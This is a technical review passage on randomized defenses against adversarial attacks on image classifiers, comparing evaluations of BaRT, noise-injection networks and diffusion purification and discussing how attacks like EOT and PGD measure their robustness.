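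The attack also uses aggregated momentum. Ordinary momentum averages over earlier draws without extra computation, but its success depended heavily on how quickly older gradients lose weight. Aggregated momentum keeps several running sums of past gradients (six in this case) that fade at different rates, and steps along their average.

The table shows the accuracy of the tuned defense against perturbations of up to 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks for testing deterministic classifiers, is combined here with EOT.

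| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

On Imagenette, the usual EOT test overestimated the defense's robust accuracy more than tenfold. Momentum made the largest difference. Aggregated momentum without the other changes left 23% accuracy, while the new loss and the skip-connection change without momentum left 51%. The new attack also applied the same types of transformation in the same order to all copies within a step. This simpler change alone reduced accuracy under standard EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.

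Taking more draws per step did not strengthen the standard attack. With 200 steps, accuracy under this attack was 74.81% with 5 draws, 74.46% with 10 and 76.06% with 20. With the new loss and the skip-connection change, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy from 66.93% to 59.61%. An evaluator who saw that more draws did not improve the standard attack could easily have concluded that the attack had reached its limit.

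AutoAttack did badly because its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be the result of a single lucky draw when the classifier is random. The same weakness affected Dziedzic and Krishnan's one-step attacks on noise defenses. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken if the classifier mislabeled it at least once during the attack, accuracy on Imagenette was 77.34%.

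These experiments also test Dziedzic and Krishnan's claim that perturbation defenses barely protect against adaptive attackers unless the network was trained on the perturbations. BaRT's classifier was trained on transformed images and still lost most of its accuracy, so training on the perturbations is not enough. Adversarially trained networks without transformations kept 37.10% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.30% on CIFAR-10 under the same budgets, more than the tuned random defense on either dataset. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its Imagenette accuracy to only 8.68%.

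The CIFAR-10 results are less conclusive. The new attack improved on standard EOT by only four points, and the defense kept nearly 30% accuracy. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked BaRT on CIFAR-10 with its non-differentiable transformations included. Their attack, which combined momentum with EOT at a budget of 0.031, left 3.40% accuracy with one transformation, 15.00% with five and 43.50% with ten. Clean accuracy ranged from 98.40% down to 92.50%.

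Greater randomness therefore seems to help in that experiment, but the attack's gradients may have been inaccurate. According to its formula, the attack takes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original, as BPDA with the identity does. In the Imagenette comparison, accuracy was eleven points higher under that approximation than under an attack using exact gradients where available. The approximation's errors should also accumulate as the number of transformations grows, so part of the increase from 3.40% to 43.50% may be due to the attack becoming weaker.

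### Ordinary PGD against random defenses

EOT became the standard way to test random defenses because the gradient from a single random draw is unreliable. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether attackers had needed it. They first attacked a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per attack. Taking ten steps and averaging five draws at each fooled the classifier every time, as did taking 50 steps with one draw each. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, both succeeded 99.0% of the time.

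They then reran five published EOT attacks with a single draw per step, adjusting only settings such as the number and size of the steps.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo's group) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie's group) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of internal values | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
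| Discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector (Roth's group) | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Discontinuous activation, which keeps only the largest values inside the network, is deterministic. Gao and colleagues included it because the original attack had relied on averaging gradients over thousands of noisy copies.

Ordinary PGD can work because many small steps also average out the randomness. The pixel whose gradient has the correct sign on 54% of draws will, over 100 small steps with one draw each, move the right way about 54 times and the wrong way about 46. If the average gradient changes little along the way, the pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting point about 79% of the time. A single step that averages 100 draws moves it in the correct direction 84% of the time, so the two methods work about equally well with 100 gradients.

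The step size has to suit the attack. For random cropping, Gao's group reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001, although the defended classifier still voted over 30 crops. Their appendix shows that PGD generally did better with small steps when used without EOT and with larger steps when used with it, probably because a noisy gradient is reliable only for a small step.

EOT helps when the defense is random enough. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that votes over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, aiming for a specific wrong label. With 1,000 gradients in total, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps with ten noise draws per step, and 34.8% of the time using 1,000 steps with one draw per step. When the standard deviation was 0.25, ordinary PGD performed well if it ran for more steps.

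This is compatible with the results on the tuned version of BaRT. Momentum, the most effective part of the new attack, averages gradients across steps, as taking small steps does. Both studies found that an attacker can handle randomness over the whole attack and does not need a precise gradient at every step. Several defenses that had seemed breakable only with EOT were weak enough to break without it.

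### Whether randomness raises the attacker's effort

Before BaRT was broken, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, measured how much harder randomness makes white-box attacks. They introduced randomized squeezing, which adds a uniform random number between −δ and δ to every colour value, clips the result to the permitted range and then applies a feature squeezer such as rounding or median smoothing. The method requires no retraining and only one pass through the network per image.

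Against attackers who did not know of the defense, the noise seems to have provided most of the protection. On ImageNet, rounding to 4 bits gave an average accuracy of 52.11% across nine attacks. Noise with δ = 0.1 gave 67.82% alone and 67.88% when followed by the same rounding. The combination also had the lowest accuracy on clean images, at 61%, compared with 68% for rounding alone and 64% for noise alone. On CIFAR-10, adding noise before a 2 × 2 median filter raised average accuracy on attacked images by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

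In the white-box tests, Sharad and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They compared randomized squeezing with random cropping and with region-based classification, which classifies random points in a small cube around the image. Their region-based classifier used one random point per classification, while the original took a vote over 10,000. They attacked cropping with EOT, the region-based method with BPDA, and randomized squeezing with a combination of both.

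The attack succeeded against all the defenses, but it needed more iterations against the random ones. Without randomness, it gave the target label a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. With randomness, it took longer to reach even 0.6. Cropping required 20 to 50 iterations, depending on the crop size. With δ = 0.1, the region-based method required 35 iterations and randomized squeezing required 45. With δ = 0.2, they required 100 and 140.

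The attacker also had to change the image more to defeat the randomized defenses. For deterministic defenses, a normalized L2 distortion below 0.02 was enough to produce a confident wrong label. For the region-based method and randomized squeezing, the distortion had to exceed 0.025 with δ = 0.1 and 0.035 with δ = 0.2. Some of the curves used in these comparisons are partly extrapolated.

Sharad and colleagues suggest that a random defense could still be useful where an attacker must work in real time or cannot distort the image much. The time limit protects most systems only weakly. An attacker can usually prepare an image in advance, and 140 iterations is a small fraction of the 30,000 gradients in the earlier EOT attacks on random cropping and on random resizing. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one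 does not make the defense more robust.

If the extra distortion were necessary, it would matter more than extra running time, because an attacker with a fixed distortion budget could not avoid it by running the attack longer. But the result measures only the distortion this attack used. Noisy gradients make an attack less efficient, so it may change pixels unnecessarily. The tuned version of BaRT also looked robust at a fixed distortion budget until the attack had a better loss and momentum.

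### What a sound evaluation includes

An evaluator of a random defense has to report the attack budget, what the attacker knows, how many copies of each image the defender classifies, and what counts as a successful attack, because researchers use different rules. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier on 90% of draws. If the evaluator averages over draws, as Sitawarin and colleagues did over ten runs, the attack is 90% successful. If the defender takes a majority vote over 500 draws, as Gao and colleagues did, it succeeds almost every time. If success requires ten wrong answers in ten draws, it succeeds 35% of the time.

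Whether to average accuracy over random draws should depend on how people will use the classifier. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error, an image that fools the classifier on 10% of draws has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The classifier's average accuracy on that image would still be 90%.

The evaluator should use exact gradients where a transformation is differentiable and compare several approximations where it is not, including treating the transformation as the identity. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building random defenses only from differentiable transformations so that others can test them reliably. Following this advice sacrifices no real robustness if the lack of a gradient only slowed down testing.

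The attack also has to run until accuracy stops falling. That took more than a thousand steps on the tuned defense, although ten are often enough for a deterministic network. Gao and colleagues advise starting with ordinary PGD and trying several step sizes before moving to more complex attacks. If a simple attack already breaks the defense, using a complicated one makes the defense seem harder to beat than it is.

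Evaluations should combine results from several attacks by using the most successful attack on each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but fail on different images, an attacker who tries both reduces accuracy to 0%, while reporting only the lowest accuracy under a single attack would give 50%.

They also list signs that an attack is failing because of gradient masking:

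- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not succeed every time.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed one of these signs. Accuracy was 80% under the original paper's white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%, below that of adversarial training without the encoding. With a random defense, an evaluator has to repeat each of these checks over many draws, because random search can produce a wrong label through an unlucky draw rather than a better adversarial image.

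BaRT's designers helped with implementation details but could not release the code or the trained network, so Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild the defense. They left out several of the original transformations, including one under patent and one that was too slow to run. Their results therefore show that a close reconstruction of BaRT is weak on Imagenette, but BaRT's exact robust accuracy on ImageNet remains unknown.

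## Experiments on training with noise and on where to add it

White-box attackers defeated many transformations that act only on the image. A defender can also add random noise inside the network and train the network with that noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan report that this combination was the most robust of the perturbation defenses they tested.

### Noise on features and noise on weights

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. The numbers in the filters, called weights, stay the same for every image, while the layers' outputs, called features, depend on the image.

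In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) placed a noise layer before every convolution. Each noise layer adds new Gaussian noise on every pass, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 on the features. Each training step updates the weights using the gradient through the noisy network. To classify an image, the defender runs it through the network several times, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the largest sum. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten passes. The 2020 benchmark calls this defense RobustNet.

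Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training set the strength of the noise. Their method can act on the image, the features or the weights, and they report that noise on the weights improved robustness even more. A weight w becomes

w + α · η,

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. If α is 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the weights. Each layer has one α, which starts at 0.25 and changes during training along with the weights.

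Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested a simpler version, ParamNet, which adds noise of a fixed strength to the weights.

### Networks that have not trained with the noise

A small amount of noise on the weights can ruin a network trained without it. In the ParamNet experiments, noise of 0.01 hardly changed clean accuracy but added no robustness. Noise of 0.02, added only at test time, made the network guess at random. Training with the noise restored clean accuracy, and with such training, noise of 0.07 made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. Dziedzic and Krishnan say that training with noise becomes necessary when the noise level roughly reaches the standard deviation of the values that receive it.

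Liu and colleagues saw the same effect with noise on the features. When they added noise layers to an already trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, its CIFAR-10 accuracy without any attack was about 20%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Training with the perturbation also helps when it is deterministic, though deterministic perturbations reduce clean accuracy less in the first place. Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 network had 91.6% clean accuracy when 50% Fourier compression was applied only after training, and 92.32% when the network was trained with the compression.

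Recovering clean accuracy does not make a network robust. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a network trained with strong Fourier compression inside every convolution. It tolerated Gaussian noise well but failed against gradient attacks, because the attacker could compute good enough gradients through the compression. The noisy networks did look robust under attack. Training with noise may have moved the class boundaries away from the images, or the noise may have made the attacker's gradients unreliable.

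### How training with noise can widen the margin

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect real robustness. If the noise is weak, the average loss under noise is approximately

L + ½ · σ² · (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues),

where L is the loss without noise and the Hessian now describes the loss as a function of the noise. They interpret the extra term as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change. This step assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true of neural networks in general.

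A case with two classes shows more exactly what the penalty does. Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over the other, and p the probability that the network gives the wrong class. If the scores are linear near the image, the extra term for noise on the image is

½ · σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖².

Training can reduce this term by making the scores less steep. The distance to the boundary is about m/‖∇m‖, so this moves the boundary farther away if the lead m stays the same. Training can also reduce the term by making the network more confident, which need not move the boundary.

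Under the linear model, a network that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.2 also has a margin of roughly 2.33 × 0.2 = 0.47, the distance to its nearest error. The same error rate at σ = 0.02 gives a margin of roughly 0.05. An attack that changes each colour value by up to 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Noise of 0.2 could therefore protect a network against very small L2 changes but leave it exposed to this attack.

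Dziedzic and Krishnan agree that training with noise limits how sharply the network's output changes, but doubt that this explains the whole effect. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained with noise was less robust to smaller attacks when they switched the noise off at test time. Some of the measured robustness therefore depended on test-time noise, but the experiment doesn't show whether that noise improved the predictions or weakened the attack.

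### Where to put the noise

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared where to add noise, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under a Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. Adding noise of 0.2 to the image and 0.1 before every later convolution made the network more robust than adding 0.2 or 0.3 to the image alone, or 0.1 to the internal layers alone. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave similar results, as they had when added to the input.

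The comparison did not hold the total amount of noise fixed. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so the winning version had noise added in 13 places, while two of the others had it in only one. Every extra noise layer also makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. The experiment supports adding more noise in more places, at least against this attack, but doesn't establish that spreading the same amount of noise over more layers is better.

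RobustNet was also much more robust than ParamNet. One of the two reasons Dziedzic and Krishnan give is that a network has about ten times as many features as weights, so the defender can randomize more values. This ratio does not hold for a single CIFAR-10 image on VGG-16, whose convolutions have about 15 million weights but produce only about 0.28 million feature values. It can hold for a large batch of images, because they all share the same weights.

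Their second reason is that the features vary about ten times as much as the weights and can therefore take more noise. But noise of the same size has a larger effect on the output when it is added to the weights. A convolution computes sums of the form Σ wᵢhᵢ, with weights w and features h, so noise of size s changes the sum by about s · ‖w‖ if added to the features and by about s · ‖h‖ if added to the weights. If the features are ten times as large as the weights, noise of 0.02 on the weights disturbs the sum as much as noise of 0.2 on the features. This explains why such weak weight noise ruins an untrained network, but it also means that the larger feature noise does not necessarily disturb the network more.

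Weight noise and feature noise also differ in structure, which may matter more. A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so a single draw of weight noise causes correlated changes across a whole feature map. Feature noise is independent at each position, so later layers can average some of it out.

Rakin and colleagues tested which noise strengths a network learns. They trained a ResNet-20 with weight noise on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked it with seven-step PGD or single-step FGSM, using a budget of 8/255.

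| Training | Clean | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 0.00% | 14.08% |
| Adversarial, noise off while making the examples | 71.00% | 18.11% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial, noise on while making the examples | 84.89% | 45.94% | 54.48% |

Under ordinary training, α, the size of the noise relative to the spread of the weights, fell below 0.01 in every layer because noise makes the training images harder to fit. In the second version, α rose to 5.856 in one layer, which probably explains the poor clean accuracy. In the third version, the attack and the training used the same noisy network. The five layers closest to the image kept substantial noise, with α between 0.049 and 0.771, but α still ended below 0.01 in 12 of the 20 layers.

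These results do not support adding noise to every layer, since adversarial training kept most of it near the image. However, the results concern noise added to weights, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found that learning the noise strengths worked poorly for noise added to features. When they trained RobustNet in a similar way, the noise usually shrank too far and the network became much less robust. They therefore set the strengths by hand, using separate values for the image and the internal layers, guided by the standard deviation of each layer's input.

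### Adding adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training attacks the current network and then trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. Dziedzic and Krishnan combined this with noise layers. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. They then attacked the networks with 200 iterations of Carlini–Wagner and with up to 1,000 iterations of PGD. The attacks on noisy networks used EOT.

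RobustNet without adversarial training did better than adversarial training alone under the Carlini–Wagner attack but worse under PGD. For one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the adversarial examples had an L2 distortion of 0.63 on RobustNet and 0.57 on the adversarially trained network. The opposite rankings under the two attacks fit the rough estimate of the margin, since the distances in the Carlini–Wagner test are far smaller than the largest change PGD could make. The adversarially trained network may also have done better under PGD because it was trained against that attack.

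The network with both noise layers and adversarial training did best overall. It outperformed adversarial training alone and, in most cases, parametric noise injection, which also includes adversarial training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, parametric noise injection was about equal to adversarial training at most distortion levels. Rakin and colleagues had reported a larger benefit from parametric noise injection, which raised a ResNet-20's accuracy by 6.8 points under PGD and 1.1 points on clean images compared with adversarial training alone.

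Dziedzic and Krishnan repeated part of the experiment on electrical recordings of fetal hearts, using a three-layer network with noise of 0.05 to 0.06. Combining noise layers with adversarial training again performed best. Noise layers alone gave less robustness against PGD than adversarial training did, so their claim that noise layers give the best robustness applies to networks that also receive adversarial training.

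### Whether the robustness survives better attacks

To test whether noisy gradients explained RobustNet's robustness, Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked it with PGD, averaging ten gradients at every step. Accuracy fell by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and averaging more gradients brought diminishing gains. They concluded that RobustNet "obfuscates the gradients by randomizing them". The Boundary attack, which needs no gradients, also failed on RobustNet, but for reasons related to the noise in the network's outputs.

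The accuracy that RobustNet kept after EOT is best read as an upper bound on its true robustness. The levelling off does not show that the attack had found the true value, since more draws did not help the standard EOT attack on the tuned version of BaRT either.

The noise layers did much worse when another group tested them. Liu and colleagues had reported 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with less than 10% for an undefended VGG network and 48% for the best earlier defense. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried the recommended noise of 0.2 and 0.1 on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, and clean accuracy fell from 79.17% to 60%. They therefore used a tenth of the noise, which gave 78.04% clean accuracy. With that setting, PGD with a budget of 8/255 produced the attacker's chosen label every time,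 even without EOT.

This is an incomplete test of the original defense because the noise was weaker. In the linear model, noise of 0.02 implies a margin of only about 0.05, so total failure at 8/255 is unsurprising. The result does show that the defense depends on noise strong enough to damage a small network. Wang and colleagues also measured, over a range of noise strengths, how much the share of failed attacks rose for each point of clean accuracy lost. Under PGD, it rose 6.17 points with noise layers and 7.37 points with adversarial training.

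Their attacker could also switch the noise off, build adversarial examples on the noise-free network and submit them to the noisy one. This worked about as well as averaging ten gradients and required a tenth of the computation. The network evidently has most of the same weaknesses with and without noise, so an attacker can often ignore the randomness.

Networks that combine noise with adversarial training have held up better. *Learn2Perturb*, a 2020 paper on learned feature noise, attacked three noisy networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using EOT to average 80 gradients at every step. Parametric noise injection kept 48.65% accuracy, a network with a learned probability distribution over its weights kept 51.19%, and the paper's own method kept 53.34%. Because all three networks were noisy, these results do not isolate the effect of the noise.

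*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its randomized defense. Accuracy remained stable under PGD with 1,000 steps and with ten random restarts. Gradient attacks lowered accuracy more than the Square attack, which uses no gradients. These results make gradient masking less likely, but the tests did not include the kind of attack that broke the tuned version of BaRT.

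### How invariance can remove the protection

Gao and colleagues argue that training a network on a random transformation destroys the protection it gave. Let F be the classifier and t a random transformation. The classifier is invariant to the transformation if

F(t(x)) = F(x)

for every image x and every draw of t. In that case the transformation never changes a label, whether the image is clean or adversarial. An attacker can ignore it, and the defended classifier is exactly as vulnerable as the original. But a defender who wants good clean accuracy has to train the classifier toward this invariance.

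They prove a version of the argument in a very simple setting. Each input is a single number x from one of two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Within a class, x follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by at most ε. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The classifier then goes through four stages:

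1. Without a defense, it predicts the sign of x.
2. The defense is on but the classifier has not adapted. The noise moves most inputs to the right, so the classifier mislabels half of the class −1.
3. Training moves the threshold from 0 to 1, which corrects for the average shift.
4. A majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness, and the classifier again predicts the sign of x.

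Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. At the first stage it is Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1), and at the third it is

Φ( (1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²) ) / Φ( 1/√(1 + σ²) ).

Under their theorem, the defense provides strictly less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant by moving its threshold and voting. The formulas give these values for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

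| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defense, no training | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defense with training | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Training and majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column agrees with the theorem, since the defense raises the survival rate and training and voting remove the gain. In the column before it, accuracy under attack as a share of all inputs is lowest when the survival rate is highest. The untrained defense appears robust because it has already misclassified many of the inputs that the attacker could have changed. Gao and colleagues also attribute the apparent robustness to errors that the defense introduces.

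They then tested the trade-off on Imagenette with a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. The attack had a budget of 8/255, and the defended network's predictions were decided by a vote over 500 random draws. With up to six BaRT transformations, fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%, leaving almost no attacked images correctly classified.

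The change was less complete with Gaussian noise. Before fine-tuning, a targeted attack almost never succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more. After fine-tuning, it succeeded far more often, though the defense still had some effect. The low success rate before fine-tuning may be weak evidence of safety, because a network that can barely recognize noisy images is also hard to steer toward a chosen label.

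### Whether the two results conflict

Dziedzic and Krishnan find that training with noise makes a noise defense effective, while Gao and colleagues find that it makes the defense ineffective. They disagree partly because they use different measures. The 2020 benchmark reports accuracy over test images, so a network that guesses at random scores badly. The survival rate leaves out images that the network misclassified before the attack. Both findings can therefore be true of the same network. In the example with ε = 0.5, training raises accuracy under attack from 60.9% to 63.8% but lowers the survival rate from 85.7% to 83.9%.

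The theorem also doesn't address the benefit of a wider margin, because a wider margin isn't possible in its setting. For any budget ε below 1, the attacker can move every input toward the other class by ε. The two classes then have means −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε, and predicting the sign of x is still the best rule, so no defense could beat the undefended classifier against this attack. An ordinary neural network, by contrast, has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, and adversarial training shows that large improvements are possible.

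*Stochastic Security*, a 2020 paper on a random purification defense, points out that a classifier that averages over all random draws is deterministic, even though each draw is random. In this example, with a single number and one threshold, averaging the votes brings back the original classifier. Around an image, where the boundary curves in thousands of directions, the averaged classifier can have a different boundary from the original.

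How much robustness remains after training should therefore depend on which perturbations the network has learned to ignore. A network can learn to recognize rotated and cropped pictures without becoming less sensitive to small changes in individual pixels. Invariance to strong Gaussian noise, by contrast, requires the decision boundary to be some distance from the input, at least if the boundary is roughly flat. Gao and colleagues' experiments fit this distinction, since BaRT lost nearly all its effect after fine-tuning, while Gaussian noise lost only part. However, any margin gained this way is a property of the trained network and does not require random noise at test time.

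Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, suggest that a defender could divide a task into independent parts, train the network to do well on each, and choose among them at random. An attack on one part would not carry over to the others, and the network would not have to become invariant to the choice. Speech recognition might allow this, because different frequency bands can each carry enough information to recognize a word.

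Wang and colleagues proposed a related defense, random switching, which trains several versions of each block of the network from different starting points and picks one version at random for every input. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.48 points. PGD at 8/255 produced the attacker's chosen label 51.1% of the time, compared with 100% for a network with weak noise layers.

That attack was probably too crude to measure how strong the defense is. Its step size was 0.1, more than three times the budget of 0.031, so each step pushed every colour value to one edge of the budget based only on the latest gradient. Small steps would have let the attack average over many random choices, which is how ordinary PGD broke several other random defenses.

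### Adversarial training with random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether adversarial training could fix the transformation defense that they had tuned and broken. They trained the network on adversarial examples from their attack, using 50 steps per example, about five times the usual number. The table compares this network with two deterministic ones, one trained with the adversarial training of Mądry's group and the other with TRADES, a 2019 variant that trains the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy. The perturbation budget is 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

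| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

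On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added more than 11 points to the random defense's accuracy under attack. The combination was still less accurate than either deterministic network, both on clean images and under attack, even though its random transformations required extra work at test time. The deterministic methods date from 2018 and 2019, so this is not a demanding comparison.

On Imagenette, the random defense had clean accuracy more than ten points higher than ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, however, was only 1.4 points less accurate than the combined defense on clean images and almost four times as accurate under attack.

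Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the failure on Imagenette to weak training examples. Their attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy stops falling, so the 50 steps used in training produce examples that are much easier to resist than those in the final test. Similarly, deterministic networks trained only against FGSM learn to resist that attack but fail against stronger ones. Randomness makes training harder for the defender in the same way that it makes the search harder for the attacker. Training with a thousand steps might produce a robust network, but it required too much compute to try.

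The CIFAR-10 comparison gave the opposite result from Dziedzic and Krishnan's, in which noise layers improved on adversarial training alone. Noise inside the network may combine better with adversarial training than image transformations do. The attacks also differed, because the 2020 benchmark predates the stronger attack by Sitawarin and colleagues. The noisy network's lead over adversarial training remains provisional until a comparable attack fails against it.

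## White-box tests of defenses that add noise and then remove or average it

A defender can add only as much noise as the classifier tolerates. Some later designs therefore use a trained model to restore the noisy image before classifying it. If the model can do this, the noise can be much stronger, and the defender hopes that the attacker's changes will disappear along with it.

### How diffusion purification works

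Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known design of this kind, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The network trains only on clean images, and the classifier needs no retraining. DiffPure treats an image a as follows:

1. It scales the colour values down slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε: x(t*) = √α · a + √(1 − α) · ε. The setting t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α falls from 1 toward 0 along the way.
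2. Starting from x(t*), the diffusion model removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the network estimates which change would make the image more probable, given how much noise remains. The defense moves the image a little in that direction and adds some fresh noise.
3. The classifier labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, t* is usually 0.1, or 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps. The noise schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives an α of about 0.90 at this step. If the model scales colours from −1 to 1, as is usual, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its L2 norm is about 9.4, compared with at most 1.74 for an attack with a budget of 8/255. After purification, the classifier still labels 89% of clean images correctly.

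Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images less alike. But too much noise destroys the images' content, so t* works best within a limited range, much like the recovery window for plain noise. In Lee and Kim's tests, robust accuracy rose as the number of noise steps increased to 200, then fell.

The proof doesn't establish how similar the two distributions are at t* = 0.1. Along the direction of a full-budget attack, the noise typically moves the image by 0.17, while the attack moves it by up to 1.74, ten times as far. A network that is sensitive to this direction could still distinguish the noisy copies of the attacked and original images. The noise alone therefore doesn't erase such an attack, so the defense also needs a denoiser that is insensitive to it. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified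 image and the clean one, but the bound is never smaller than the size of the attack, so it doesn't show that purification removes any of the attack.

Later measurements also cast doubt on whether DiffPure restores the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the effect of a perturbation and seldom reverse it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove adversarial changes.

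### The first results

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack and averaged gradients over 20 draws of the noise. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, over five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, it kept 40.93%, three points more than the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

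DiffPure also did well against types of attack that adversarial training had not covered. Under one that bends the image slightly instead of changing colour values directly, accuracy was 55.0% with DiffPure, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks.

When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that the extra randomness strengthened the defense. But AutoAttack works poorly against random defenses, as it did against the tuned version of BaRT, so the randomness could also have weakened the attack.

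*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later reported a similar comparison with a stronger attack. Accuracy was 45.83% with random reverse steps and 41.21% with deterministic ones, a gap of less than five points, compared with 31 in the earlier study. The two studies used different deterministic samplers, but the result suggests that much of the apparent benefit of randomness came from the earlier study's weaker attack.

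### Why the gradients mattered

The denoising steps are differentiable, so an attacker can in principle compute an exact gradient through the whole defense. This takes a lot of memory because ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every denoising step until it has computed the gradient. Many early tests avoided this by using BPDA and treating the purifier as the identity function when computing the gradient.

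According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, diffusion purifiers, unlike JPEG compression or blurring, make large structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

Nie and colleagues computed gradients through DiffPure with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation alongside the first and needs little memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate process that removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the entire computation fit in memory and they could differentiate it directly. Under a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

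They tested other purifiers in the same way, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP and GDMP are related to DiffPure, while DISCO is a network that predicts clean colour values from nearby pixels. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, whichever is lower.

| Defense | Accuracy when the attacker uses the identity | Accuracy when the attacker differentiates the defense |
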